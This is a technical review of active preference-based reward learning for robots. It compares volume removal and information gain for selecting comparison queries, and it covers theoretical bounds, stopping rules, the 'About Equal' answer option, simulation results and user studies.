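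for any c between 0 and 1, where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probability p. (They also allow a noise constant for each pair, set to 1 here.) The reason is that the posterior is log-concave, so the values of w·ψ can't bunch too tightly around zero. At most a fraction c of the probability lies within cσ/2 of zero, and candidates farther out would give a fairly predictable answer. With the best choice of c, the bound is about 0.09 bits for σ = 4 and 0.53 bits for σ = 20, and it approaches 1 bit as σ grows. The argument needs only a log-concave posterior and a balanced question, so it holds for pairs of trajectories too. It gives a practical reading of information gain, which is high when the question is balanced and the candidates disagree strongly about it.

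Canal and colleagues also connect entropy to the error of the estimate. For a log-concave posterior, low entropy goes together with a low determinant of Σ, which they call the posterior volume. This volume measures the spread of the normalized posterior and is unrelated to the volume that volume removal cuts away. A low determinant is necessary for a low mean squared error but doesn't ensure it. With two features, a posterior with variances of 1 and 0.0001 has a determinant of only 0.0001, yet its mean squared error is about 1 because one weight is still uncertain. So a robot can gain a lot of information and still be badly wrong about some weight.

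They then prove limits on how quickly anyone can learn w. If w starts out uniformly distributed over a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the mean squared error after i comparisons is at least d · 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe), however the learner chooses them. The square root of this bound is a floor on the typical error, and it halves only once every d comparisons. With four dimensions, 12 comparisons lower this floor by a factor of 8.

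For an upper limit, they analyze a substitute for information gain that always asks an evenly balanced question in the direction of the largest projected variance. The expected number of comparisons until |Σ|^(1/d) falls below a threshold ε is at most of order

d log(1/ε) + (d² / (ε k²)) log(1/ε)

where k is a lower limit on how reliable the answers are. Every strategy needs at least on the order of d log(1/ε). If people make no mistakes, the term with k vanishes, and the substitute is optimal up to a constant factor. With noisy answers, that term can be much larger than the other, and it grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the theorem leaves a wide gap between what the method achieves and what might be possible.

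This theorem doesn't carry over directly to robots. It assumes that the learner can place the plane anywhere, and so can split the posterior evenly in the direction with the largest variance. A robot can only use trajectories that its dynamics allow, and a plane through the origin may not split the posterior evenly in that direction. The theorem also covers the substitute, not information gain, although from the same posterior the question with the highest information gain lowers the expected entropy by at least as much as the question the substitute picks.

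In simulations with 10,000 foods and four dimensions, the substitute and an approximation that cuts through the posterior mean, which needs less computation, both performed about as well as information gain over 80 comparisons. All three beat random questions and two earlier algorithms, even when the simulated people answered by a different noise model than the methods assumed. Canal and colleagues did not test these methods against volume removal.

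### When to stop asking

Because information gain has a natural zero, Bıyık and colleagues could also use it to decide when the robot has asked enough. They give every question a cost c(Q), for instance for the time it takes to answer, and have the robot choose the question with the highest value of

I(w; q | Q) − c(Q)

The robot stops if the best available value is negative. According to the paper, this result holds only for information gain and would be hard to adapt to volume removal. One obstacle is that a balanced question removes half the volume no matter how much the robot already knows, so its score doesn't show when further questions have become redundant.

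"Asking Easy Questions" proves that the robot should stop asking questions if and only if the best available question has a negative value, meaning that its expected information gain is smaller than the penalty for asking it. The total information from a series of questions is the sum of what each answer adds to the earlier ones. By submodularity, no answer adds more than it would if the robot asked its question now. Each question in the series is therefore worth at most as much as the best single question now, so if that question has a negative value, so does the whole series.

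This reasoning has the same gap as the original greedy guarantee. It holds if the robot fixes its list of further questions now, but not if the list depends on the answers. The stopping rule is still reasonable, but it can make the robot stop too early. In the example with candidates A and B, suppose each question costs 0.25 bits. The best question gains only 0.21, so under the rule the robot stops. It could instead ask that question, then ask another only if the person picks ξ₂, which happens 18 percent of the time. This plan gains 0.307 bits on average and costs 0.295, so stopping at once was a slight mistake. The theorem also appears in the journal version, where Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the greedy guarantee.

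To test it, they used a cost that favors questions where the two trajectories differ mainly in one feature, since such questions may be easier to interpret:

c(Q) = ε − |ψ_a| + |ψ_b|

Here ψ_a is the largest component of ψ in absolute value, ψ_b is the second largest, and ε is a constant. They set ε using 100 simulated users. For each user, they found the point where the alignment metric had leveled off, staying within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row, and recorded the ε that would have made the best value zero there. They then averaged these ε values and tested the rule on 100 new simulated users. In all four tasks, the robot stopped when the total information gained minus the total cost was close to its maximum. A constant cost per question gave similar results.

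The test shows that the rule works when the designer has a good value for ε, but finding that value required the true weights of 100 simulated users, and these weights are unknown for real people. Without them, a designer has to decide how many bits of information justify a minute of the user's time. The simulated users also answered according to the response model the robot assumed, so the robot's estimates of information gain were about as accurate as they could be.

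## Does volume removal favor questions that nobody can answer?

Volume removal scores a question only by how probable each answer is under the robot's current posterior. In "Asking Easy Questions", Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question showing the same trajectory K times gets the highest possible score, and they described an unanswerable question that ties with an easy one. Both objections are correct for the objective as they wrote it. It is less clear how far they apply to the earlier programs, because the earlier papers also used a second likelihood function, which reverses the ranking.

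### The theorem about identical trajectories

If p_q is the predicted probability of answer q, the expected volume removed is 1 − Σ_q p_q². The K probabilities add up to 1, so

0 ≤ Σ_q (p_q − 1/K)² = Σ_q p_q² − 1/K

The sum of squares is therefore at least 1/K, so no question can score above 1 − 1/K. A question with K identical trajectories reaches this maximum, which is 0.5 for two copies and 0.75 for four, because the trajectories have equal reward under every w and the softmax gives each answer a probability of 1/K. The person's answer is useless, because every w gives it the same probability and Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged.

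The 2019 paper calls a question with two identical trajectories "the global solution", while the journal version by Bıyık and colleagues calls it "a global solution". The journal wording is accurate because every evenly balanced question gets the same score, and there are usually many of them. Swapping the two trajectories of a pair turns ψ into −ψ and the predicted probability p into 1 − p. If ψ can change gradually from one to the other, p must equal ½ somewhere along the way, and with two or more features the path can avoid ψ = 0. The identical pair, which has ψ = 0, is therefore one point on a surface of top-scoring questions, many of which a person could answer.

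The printed proof differs from this one in its middle line, which squares the probabilities for each w separately and then averages:

1 − E_w[Σ_q P(q | Q, w)²]

The same bound holds for each w, so the conclusion stands. But this expression is a different score, which measures how undecided each candidate person would be, so a question that every candidate could answer with certainty would score 0. The version with predicted probabilities matches the paper's sampled objective, and the paper's example of a tie works only with that version.

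### An unanswerable question and an easy one

In the example, every candidate would answer question A by guessing. Half of the candidates would almost certainly answer question B with ξ₁ and the other half with ξ₂, so the person would find it easy whichever candidate describes them.

Volume removal gives both the top score of 0.5, while information gain gives A nothing and B nearly a full bit.

The household robot's choice between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second is the authors' example of a question like A. A choice between 2 and 8 meters per second would split the possible speeds at the same point. If a person's dislike of a speed grows with the square of its distance from their ideal, the difference in reward is 30 times larger for 2 and 8 than for 4.9 and 5.1, whatever the ideal is. People could easily answer the wider question. Volume removal scores both questions 0.5, so it favors neither.

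### Scoring three questions by hand

An example with only two candidates shows the size of the problem. Suppose the person's weights for speed and gap are equally likely to be (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so they either like or dislike speed and don't care about the gap. The robot can show two cars whose speeds differ by 0, 0.2 or 3 on the scale from 0 to 3. The cars' rewards then differ by the same amount, in opposite directions for the two candidates.

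| Difference in speed | Chance that someone who likes speed picks the faster car | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Volume removal gives the last question and the 0.2 question the same score, but one answer to the last question moves the robot from even odds to about 95 percent confidence. An answer to the 0.2 question multiplies the odds by only e^0.2, so the robot needs 15 more answers in one direction than in the other to become equally confident. This takes about 150 questions on average, because the person gives the answer that fits their weights only 55 percent of the time.

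The ties in this table occur because the odds are even. If the robot has learned a little and gives the first candidate a probability of 0.6, it predicts that the faster car will be chosen with probability 0.59 in the easy question, where the speed difference is 3. That question removes an expected volume of 0.484. The question with a difference of 0.2 removes 0.4998, and the identical pair still removes 0.5. Volume removal now ranks the identical pair above the nearly identical one, and both above the easy question, which still has an information gain of 0.70 bits.

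This happens because the predicted probability is approximately ½ + ¼ w̄·ψ when ψ is short, where w̄ is the mean of the posterior. Making ψ ten times shorter brings the prediction ten times closer to ½, whatever direction ψ points in. A long ψ gets as close only if it points in nearly the right direction. Pairs of similar trajectories have a short ψ, so they have an advantage when a robot picks from a stored set in which few or no pairs are exactly balanced. The objection is therefore stronger than a tie suggests, because the softmax version of volume removal leans toward hard questions in a realistic posterior.

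### The other likelihood

The earlier papers sampled the posterior with the truncated function min(1, exp(I w·ψ)) instead of the softmax. If the robot also used this function in the max-min objective, the scores would be very different.

For the identical pair, w·ψ is 0 and the function equals 1 for both answers. Neither answer removes anything, so this pair, which scored highest under the softmax, now has the lowest score, 0. With the even odds in the table, a difference of 0.2 removes (1 − e^−0.2)/2, or about 0.09, and a difference of 3 removes (1 − e^−3)/2, or about 0.48.

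The truncated values aren't proper probabilities, since the two answers add up to 1 + exp(−|w·ψ|) instead of 1. The excess is largest when the person is undecided. As a result, the volumes removed by the two possible answers add up to

1 − E_w[exp(−|w·ψ|)]

which is 0 if every candidate is indifferent and approaches 1 if every candidate has a strong preference. A question scores well on the smaller of the two volumes only if it is balanced and the candidates feel strongly about it. This is close to what information gain rewards, though the penalty for near-ties is milder. The pair with a difference of 0.2 gets about a fifth of the score of the pair with a difference of 3, whereas information gain gives it about a hundredth.

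The published descriptions don't show whether the early programs scored questions with the softmax or the truncated function. Sadigh defines the update function as the softmax, states the objective with it, and then replaces it with the truncated function under the same symbol. The proof of the greedy guarantee needs the softmax, because it uses the fact that the volume removed by one answer equals the probability of the other. Bıyık and Sadigh also use one symbol for both functions, and they introduce the truncated one to speed up sampling, just before they state the objective. They interpret the objective as maximizing the entropy of the person's answer, which makes sense for proper probabilities.

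Bıyık and colleagues, by contrast, used the softmax as their response model in the 2019 experiments, so their theorem applies to volume removal as they defined it. Whether it also applies to the 2017 and 2018 results depends on a detail that the publications don't specify.

The 2017 simulations give only indirect evidence. The estimate came close to the true weights in 200 questions, which would have been very unlikely if most questions had compared nearly identical trajectories. Under either function, an answer changes the odds between two weight vectors by a factor of at most about e^(2‖ψ‖), which is close to 1 for such pairs. The program may have avoided them by scoring questions with the truncated function, or its optimizer may have settled on balanced pairs with a large ‖ψ‖.

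Information gain is much less sensitive to this choice. With the truncated values in its formula instead of the softmax, the three questions score 0, 0.013 and 0.76, in the same order as before. Biyik and colleagues say they moved to information gain partly because of volume removal's failure cases, though they still sampled with the truncated function in 2024.

### Why volume removal can still work

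Bıyık and colleagues accept that volume removal worked well in earlier studies, and they write that it works "not despite the non-convexity of the optimization problem, but because of it". A solver that adjusts two trajectories step by step tends to stop at a local optimum, which may be a far more informative question than a pair of identical trajectories.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the solver can find a good question without failing. It starts from a random pair and moves toward the surface where the two answers are equally likely. It can stop wherever it reaches that surface, and most of those points aren't at ψ = 0. However, the score is no higher for questions on the surface that people can answer more easily, so it doesn't guide the solver toward them.

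The protection disappears when the robot searches a stored set of questions, as it did in the main 2019 simulations. A better optimizer can therefore make volume removal worse, because a search that can't get stuck returns the most balanced pair in the set, however similar its two trajectories are.

A question can be hard to answer even when its two trajectories aren't identical. Bıyık and colleagues cite Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) for this point. That paper, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, extended volume removal to questions with more than two trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues' paper on the APReL library goes further and calls the volume removal optimization "ill-posed".

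### The "About Equal" option

One repair is to let people say that they can't choose. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "About Equal", and build on a 1977 model by Krishnan in which people have a threshold of indifference. The parameter δ ≥ 0 is the smallest difference that a person perceives:

P(ξ₁ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(ξ₂ | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(About Equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(ξ₁ | w) · P(ξ₂ | w)

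The three probabilities add up to 1. If δ is 0, the third answer has probability zero and the other two follow the ordinary softmax. The larger δ is, the more one trajectory's reward must exceed the other's before the person is likely to pick it.

With three possible answers, the highest volume removal score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667, and a question reaches it only if all three answers are equally likely. For an identical pair, the probability of "About Equal" is (e^δ − 1)/(e^δ + 1). Bıyık and colleagues set δ = 1, which gives 0.46, with 0.27 for each trajectory. The identical pair therefore scores 0.642 and is no longer a global optimum.

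The "About Equal" option removes the trivial optimum only if δ is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. At δ = ln 2, an identical pair makes all three answers equally likely, so it is again a perfect question for volume removal. For smaller δ, "About Equal" has a probability below one third for every pair and is most probable for an identical pair. That pair therefore comes closest to three equal probabilities and remains the best question.

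Even at δ = 1, volume removal doesn't rank the questions sensibly. With the same two equally likely candidates as before, the scores are:

| Difference in reward | Chance of "About Equal" | Expected volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.642 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.643 | 0.008 |
| 1.3 | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.586 | 0.77 |

When people can answer "About Equal", the best question for volume removal is one that gets that answer a third of the time. A question comparing two identical trajectories still beats the easiest question, because "About Equal" is too predictable when the person rarely says it. The option therefore stops identical trajectories from being the exact optimum, but volume removal still prefers fairly hard questions. In simulations, the option helped volume removal, though information gain still learned faster.

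The value δ = 1 also implies that someone who sees the same trajectory twice will pick one of the copies more than half the time. Most people would probably notice that the copies are the same, so a larger δ would better describe their answers to identical pairs. It would also make the repair more effective. At δ = 3, the probability of "About Equal" for an identical pair is 0.91 and its score falls to 0.18, well below the 0.63 of the pair with a difference of 3. However, δ affects the answers to every pair, so the model then also predicts that people will call many clearly different pairs equal.

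In practice δ differs between people, and the robot doesn't know its value. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues give two ways to deal with this under information gain. The robot can average the information about w over the possible values of δ, which requires a fresh set of samples of w for each value. Or it can learn w and δ together, which takes less computation but uses some questions to learn δ, which matters less than w.

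As a side effect of the joint version, information gain no longer ranks an identical pair last with a score of zero, though the pair is still useless for learning the reward. The answer gives no information about w, but it does give some about δ, because people with a higher threshold are more likely to answer "About Equal". If δ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the range used for the paper's simulated users, such a question has an information gain of about a sixth of a bit.

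### Requiring the trajectories to differ

A more direct fix is to exclude pairs of trajectories that are identical or too similar, for instance by requiring ‖ψ‖ to be above some minimum. This also limits the advantage that pairs with a small ‖ψ‖ have when questions are chosen from a stored set.

Two trajectories can differ a lot and still be equally good. A question with ψ = (2, −1.5) compares two obviously different ways of driving, but a person with weights (0.6, 0.8) for speed and gap has no preference between them. The increase of 2 in speed adds 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the reward, and the decrease of 1.5 in the gap subtracts 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A minimum length for ψ ensures that people can tell the trajectories apart, but they may still have to guess which is better.

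The disagreement method of Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, as Bıyık and colleagues describe it in the APReL paper, looks for two weight vectors that are both probable and in strong disagreement. A planner finds the best trajectory for each, and the robot shows the person those two trajectories. Each trajectory scores at least as high as the other under its own weight vector, so the question separates the two vectors unless the trajectories score equally under both. The non-active version in the 2017 simulations also built its questions from two weight vectors, but drew them at random.

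No selection rule can keep questions easy until the end of learning. Suppose the robot has narrowed the weights down to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and each feature still ranges from 0 to 3. The pair of trajectories that best separates these candidates has ψ = (3, −3), which gives reward differences of −0.6 and 0.6. Even for this pair, the person picks the trajectory that fits their weights only 65 percent of the time, and the information gain is 0.06 bits. As the remaining candidates become more alike, they predict the same answers to all the easy questions, and only hard ones can distinguish them. Information gain has the advantage of avoiding hard questions while easier, more informative ones are available.

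### What predicted answers leave out

Replacing volume with another measure of unpredictability, such as the entropy of the predicted answer, wouldn't solve the problem, because a score that depends only on the predicted probabilities doesn't distinguish the robot's uncertainty about the person's preferences from the person's own indecision.

To tell them apart, the score has to use the answer probabilities for each w separately, before averaging. Information gain does this by subtracting the human's uncertainty. The printed middle line of the 2019 proof, which was the wrong expression for volume removal, suggests another way. Subtracting it from the true volume removal score leaves

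Σ_q Var_w[P(q | Q, w)]

the variance of each answer's probability across the candidates, summed over the answers. For the three questions about speed, this is 0, about 0.005 and 0.41, the same order as under information gain. It is zero whenever all candidates would answer alike, whether they are all certain or all guessing.

The two sides don't disagree on this point, since the 2019 objection relies only on Sadigh's own proof that the pairwise objective depends solely on the predicted answers.

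## Which method learns faster with simulated users

Volume removal can give its top score to questions that nobody can answer, but this slows learning only if such questions come up often. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks with simulated users. The robot learned the reward weights faster with information gain in all four, whether or not users could answer "About Equal".

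### The 2019 comparison

For each task (the linear system, Driver, Tosser and Fetch), Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 true weight vectors at random from the unit sphere, each representing a different simulated person. They generated 500,000 pairs of trajectories from random control inputs, and the robot picked its questions from this pool. It represented the posterior with 100 samples. In the first set of runs, the simulated people had to choose one of the two trajectories. In the second, they could also answer "About Equal", with δ = 1.

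Bıyık and colleagues published the alignment scores as curves, without a table of values. The standard errors across the 100 people are so small that they are mostly invisible on the plots. Bıyık and colleagues note in the journal version that the "About Equal" option greatly improved volume removal, but information gain stayed ahead. The journal version and Bıyık's dissertation repeat this comparison, so they add no independent evidence.

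The 2019 paper gives numbers for wrong answers, where the person picks the trajectory that is worse under their own weights. The table shows averages per simulated person, and the number after the slash in the last two columns is how often they answered "About Equal".

| Task | Information gain, forced choice | Volume removal, forced choice | Information gain, with "About Equal" | Volume removal, with "About Equal" |
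|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

When people had to choose, they made 1.5 to 2.1 times as many mistakes under volume removal as under information gain. Most of volume removal's questions were still answerable. At δ = 1, no pair gets the answer "About Equal" more than 46 percent of the time, so runs that averaged 11.4 such answers must have had at least 25 questions. If the forced-choice runs were as long, people answered at least three quarters of volume removal's questions correctly, compared with the half they would have gotten right by guessing.

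Information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions, when the candidate weights still make strongly conflicting predictions and the pool therefore contains many questions that are both easy and informative. Bıyık and colleagues think this drop in early mistakes leads to faster learning. However, the robot in these simulations has an exact model of how often simulated users make mistakes, so a wrong answer to a hard question misleads it very little. Volume removal learns more slowly mainly because a right answer to a hard question also teaches the robot very little.

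The 2019 paper also reports that information gain did "slightly better than uniformly random querying" in the number of wrong answers, so volume removal's questions must have been harder than questions picked at random from the pool. This comparison doesn't measure learning speed, because a random question can be easy to answer even when the robot could have predicted the answer. The journal version omits the remark.

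### Replacing the pool

The previous section explained why searching a stored pool puts volume removal at a disadvantage, and using only 100 samples makes this worse. Suppose an easy question splits the candidates into two confident halves, and a hard one has rewards that differ by only 0.2 for every candidate. Both have a true predicted probability of exactly ½. With 100 independent samples, the robot's estimate of this probability is typically off by 0.05 for the easy question and by 0.005 for the hard one. The expected volume removed is ½ − 2(p − ½)², so these errors lower it by 0.005 on average for the easy question and by only 0.00005 for the hard one. Volume removal will therefore usually rank the hard question higher, even though the two questions' true values are equal. Under information gain, the easy question scores so much higher that sampling error hardly matters.

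Bıyık and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without a pool, optimizing over the continuous control inputs. They left out Fetch, where each trajectory takes 19 control inputs, because the optimization would have taken too much computation. On the other three tasks, the robot again learned faster with information gain, both with and without the "About Equal" option. A continuous optimizer can adjust an easy question until its estimated probability is exactly ½, so sampling error no longer favors the hard one. The pool alone therefore does not explain the advantage of information gain.

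Because these experiments scored volume removal's questions with the softmax, they don't show how it would have done with the truncated likelihood.

### Ignoring the "About Equal" answers

The "About Equal" option might speed up learning in two ways. People make fewer mistakes when they don't have to guess, and the answer shows that the two rewards are close. To separate these effects, Bıyık and colleagues ran the simulations with 100 new simulated users and had the robot either learn from "About Equal" answers or ignore them. When the robot ignored an answer, it also removed the question from the pool to avoid asking it again.

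With both volume removal and information gain, the robot learned faster on Driver, Tosser and Fetch when it used "About Equal" answers. On the linear system, the difference was very small. A shortage of these answers doesn't explain the exception, because under volume removal people answered "About Equal" more often on the linear system than on any other task.

The option also helped when the robot didn't know each person's δ. Bıyık and colleagues tested this only for information gain, drawing δ at random between 0 and 2. The robot learned more slowly than when it knew δ, but still faster than with forced choices.

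### How the gap depends on noise

Since the two rules differ only when people make mistakes, the gap between them depends on how inconsistent the simulated people are, which the researchers choose. The softmax can include a coefficient β that multiplies the rewards, and a larger β makes the simulated answers more consistent. Bıyık reports using β = 1 in these experiments.

The features were scaled to have a variance of 1 under random control inputs. If they are also uncorrelated, the rewards of two random trajectories typically differ by about 1.4. With β = 1, the simulated person mistakenly picks the worse of two such trajectories about 20 percent of the time.

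In the earlier example with one candidate who likes speed and one who dislikes it, volume removal with β = 1 could pick the speed difference of 0.2, which is 100 times less informative than the difference of 3. If β were 20, the smaller difference would give 0.87 bits and the larger almost exactly 1, so the robot would lose little information by picking the smaller one. Volume removal could still pick identical pairs, but nearly identical ones would no longer be a problem.

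### Comparisons by other groups

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, compared the published information gain code with a rule of their own, which aims at good behavior instead of accurate weights. They didn't include volume removal, but their results show how well information gain works when other researchers test it. On Driver, with ten questions and 200 repetitions, information gain came closer to the true weights than their rule did, and they describe this as reproducing the 2019 results. Simulated users answered its questions correctly with an average probability of 0.84, slightly below the 0.87 that Wilde and colleagues cite from the original paper.

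Information gain did worse in tasks with more features than the four to six in the 2019 tasks. Wilde and colleagues added features to Driver, such as lateral acceleration and minimum speed, and found that neither rule made much progress on the weights in ten questions. In a third task, a mobile robot crossed a space with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable, and both rules learned the resulting 19 weights equally poorly. The small number of questions must be part of the reason. In the related setting that Canal and colleagues analyzed, the lower bound on the typical error for 19 weights halves only once every 19 comparisons, whatever the selection rule.

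The mobile robot task also suggests that the choice between volume removal and information gain would matter least when people rarely answer wrongly. The simulated people answered correctly with a probability of 0.99 under both rules that Wilde and colleagues tested. A person's answer then has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so subtracting that entropy, as information gain does, would hardly change the ranking of balanced questions.

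More recent work often uses information gain as the baseline for comparison. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tests a new way of generating questions on grid worlds and street maps. One of its two main baselines picks questions by information gain from randomly generated trajectories. The other, which doesn't use volume removal either, shows trajectories from a policy trained on the robot's current average estimate.

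The APReL library would make a direct comparison easy because it includes both rules, as well as disagreement, regret and Thompson sampling, which draws reward weights at random from the posterior. Bıyık and colleagues describe the software but report no benchmark results. The library selects trajectories from a predefined set, so a benchmark using it unmodified would have the same bias against volume removal as the 2019 pool.

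### What simulated users can show

The simulated people in the 2019 experiment fit the robot's assumptions almost perfectly. They answered by the softmax rule, their rewards were linear, and the robot knew all the features they cared about. When these assumptions hold exactly, and apart from sampling error, no other rule for choosing a single question from the same pool reduces entropy more on average than information gain.

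The result was still uncertain in advance, because greedy information gain isn't guaranteed to come close to the best adaptive strategy, and low entropy doesn't ensure a good estimate of every weight. In the experiment, the one-step advantage did lead to a better estimate of the direction of w over a whole series of questions. Assuming the softmax didn't favor only information gain, since the guarantee for volume removal also assumes it.

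The softmax matters more for information gain than for volume removal, because information gain also uses it to predict which questions people will find hard. For simulated people, this model of difficulty is correct because their answers are generated from the same softmax.

Some of the simulated users also had unrealistic preferences, because their true weights were equally likely to point in any direction. Wilde and colleagues, who sampled weights in the same way, point out that this includes irrational users. For example, a negative weight on heading encourages the car not to follow the road. The average over 100 random users is therefore strongly influenced by preferences that few real passengers would have.

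### What the alignment metric misses

Alignment measures the angle between the true and learned weights, but a robot needs the weights only to choose a trajectory. Suppose a car has three possible trajectories, with speed and gap features of (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). The middle one is best whenever the weights point between about 27 and 63 degrees from the speed axis.

| True direction | Learned direction | Alignment | Best trajectory | Trajectory chosen | Reward lost |
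|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 60° | 0.87 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | none |
| 0° | 30° | 0.87 | (3, 0) | (2, 2) | one third |

Both estimates are off by 30 degrees, so they have the same alignment, but the first leads to perfect behavior while the second gives the person only two thirds of the achievable reward.

Wilde and colleagues found the same thing in the Driver task. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared the errors in the weights with the errors in the resulting behavior. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the behavior errors took only a few distinct values because many different weights led to the same trajectory.

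They then tested whether the behavior error or the weight error better predicts errors in the car's behavior in new situations. For each of 40 random users, they generated 200 estimates of the weights and tested them in five scenarios where the other car started from a different position. The behavior error in the original scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with the behavior error in the new ones, compared with 0.28 for the weight error. With the additional features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the mobile robot task, neither error predicted performance on new routes, because each feature described only one part of the space.

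In the Driver task, estimates with an alignment above about 0.98 led to the best trajectory in every test scenario, but results below that varied widely. A faster rise in alignment therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robot will behave better sooner.

*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) uses two measures besides alignment, relative reward and log-likelihood. Relative reward compares the reward the robot collects using the learned weights with the reward it would collect using the true ones. Log-likelihood measures how well the posterior predicts a person's answers to a new set of random questions. It doesn't require the true weights, so it also works with real people.

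According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), earlier studies found that information gain outperforms older methods such as volume removal on both log-likelihood and alignment. The advantage is therefore less likely to result from using alignment as the score. But log-likelihood also measures how well the robot predicts answers, and a robot can predict most answers correctly and still choose the wrong trajectory.

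## What people reported when robots asked them questions

Real people have no true weights for researchers to look up, so studies with them rely on what participants report about the questions and the robot's learned behavior. Such reports form part of the case against volume removal. In "Asking Easy Questions", Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier research showing that robots frustrate people by asking difficult questions, and that people want a way to say they are unsure.

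Sadigh and colleagues ran the first study with real people in 2017, when they introduced volume removal and tested it in driving simulations. The study did not include information gain. The robot learned similar rewards from different participants. Perhaps people largely agree about driving, since hardly anyone wants to leave the road or hit another car, or perhaps the features were too coarse to pick up personal differences.

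### Training a real arm with volume removal

The keyboard study on the Fetch arm, which Palan and colleagues first published in 2019, shows what volume removal was like to use. Fifteen people each trained the robot twice, once with demonstrations alone and once with a demonstration and comparisons chosen by volume removal. Six had some experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. The researchers varied which version came first, and set the amounts of training so that a simulated user reached about the same accuracy with either. Afterwards, each participant watched the real arm perform three runs with each learned reward, in a layout different from the one used for training.

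Participants judged the version with comparisons better at the task and preferred it as the system they would use again (p = 0.0201 for each). They did not rate it as easier to use (p = 0.297), although many had struggled to steer the arm with the keyboard. One likely reason is that both versions began with the keyboard. Another is that the robot took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so participants waited more than 11 minutes for 15 questions during a training session of about half an hour. Several complained about the delay. With only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in ease of use.

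One participant had trouble understanding the questions: "It was tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were [asking]." The participant suggested that the system could point out, for example, which trajectory avoided a collision better. Palan and colleagues took the comment as a reason to make questions easier to interpret. In the journal version, published after information gain had been introduced, Bıyık and colleagues say the same comment highlights that volume removal may generate extremely difficult questions. The earlier reading fits the comment better, because the participant wanted to know how the two trajectories were meant to differ, which can be unclear even if one is much better than the other. The comment is also a single remark from a study that had no information gain condition.

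### The two rules side by side

In the 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain on the same people. Fifteen participants worked with the Driver and Tosser simulations, and 12 with the physical Fetch arm. For each task, a participant answered 15 questions from each method, mixed in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. They had to pick one of two trajectories, with no "About Equal" option. For the Fetch arm, the researchers also dropped average speed from the features and had the arm move straight to its final position instead of following 19 separate control inputs.

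After each question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree) and answered yes or no to whether they could tell the two trajectories apart. At the end of the Driver and Tosser tasks, they watched one trajectory optimized for the weights the robot had learned with information gain and one for the weights learned with volume removal. They then rated how far they agreed that the information gain trajectory matched their preferences better. Bıyık and colleagues skipped this step for Fetch because computing the best trajectory for the arm would have taken too long.

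| Result in favor of information gain | Driver (15 people) | Tosser (15 people) | Fetch (12 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions rated easier | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 | p < 0.005 |
| Fewer pairs that people couldn't tell apart | p < 0.05 | p < 0.005 | not significant |
| Final behavior preferred | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | not tested |

Unlike simulations, the ease ratings can show whether the questions that the softmax model predicts will be hard are hard for real people. On all three tasks, the method that takes predicted difficulty into account produced questions that people found easier on average.

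On Fetch, people rated volume removal's questions as harder but didn't report significantly more pairs that they couldn't tell apart, possibly because the group was smaller. The result also fits the earlier point that clearly different trajectories can be equally good. For example, one arm movement may stay farther from the obstacle while the other gets closer to the goal.

After only 15 questions per method, participants preferred the behavior that came from information gain. These final ratings are the most direct evidence of whether the difference between the methods matters, because participants judged behavior instead of weights.

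### How much weight the ratings can carry

Each person rated 15 questions per method, for a total of 225 ratings per method in each of Driver and Tosser. Ratings from the same person aren't independent, and Bıyık and colleagues don't say whether their two-sample t-test compared all the ratings or one average per person. Suppose single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and personal averages have one of 1 point. With 225 ratings per method, a gap of about 0.5 points between the methods would be enough for p < 0.005. With 15 averages per method, the gap would have to be about 1.1 points. The paper shows the mean ratings only as bars in a chart, so readers can't tell from the p-values whether the difference was slight or large.

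Treating every rating as a separate observation would also exaggerate how well the result generalizes to other people. If three participants had found volume removal's questions nearly impossible and the other 12 had noticed no difference, 225 ratings could still produce a tiny p-value. The final ratings don't have this problem, since each person gave only one per task, but those for Driver and Tosser came from the same 15 people.

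Several design choices may have widened the gap. Mixing the questions spread practice and fatigue evenly over both methods, but it also put hard questions next to easy ones, which may have made the hard ones seem worse than they would have in a session of only hard questions. As the paper describes it, the final rating always used a statement that the information gain trajectory was the better one. People who tend to agree with statements would then favor information gain, though this can't explain the ease ratings, where the same statement followed every question.

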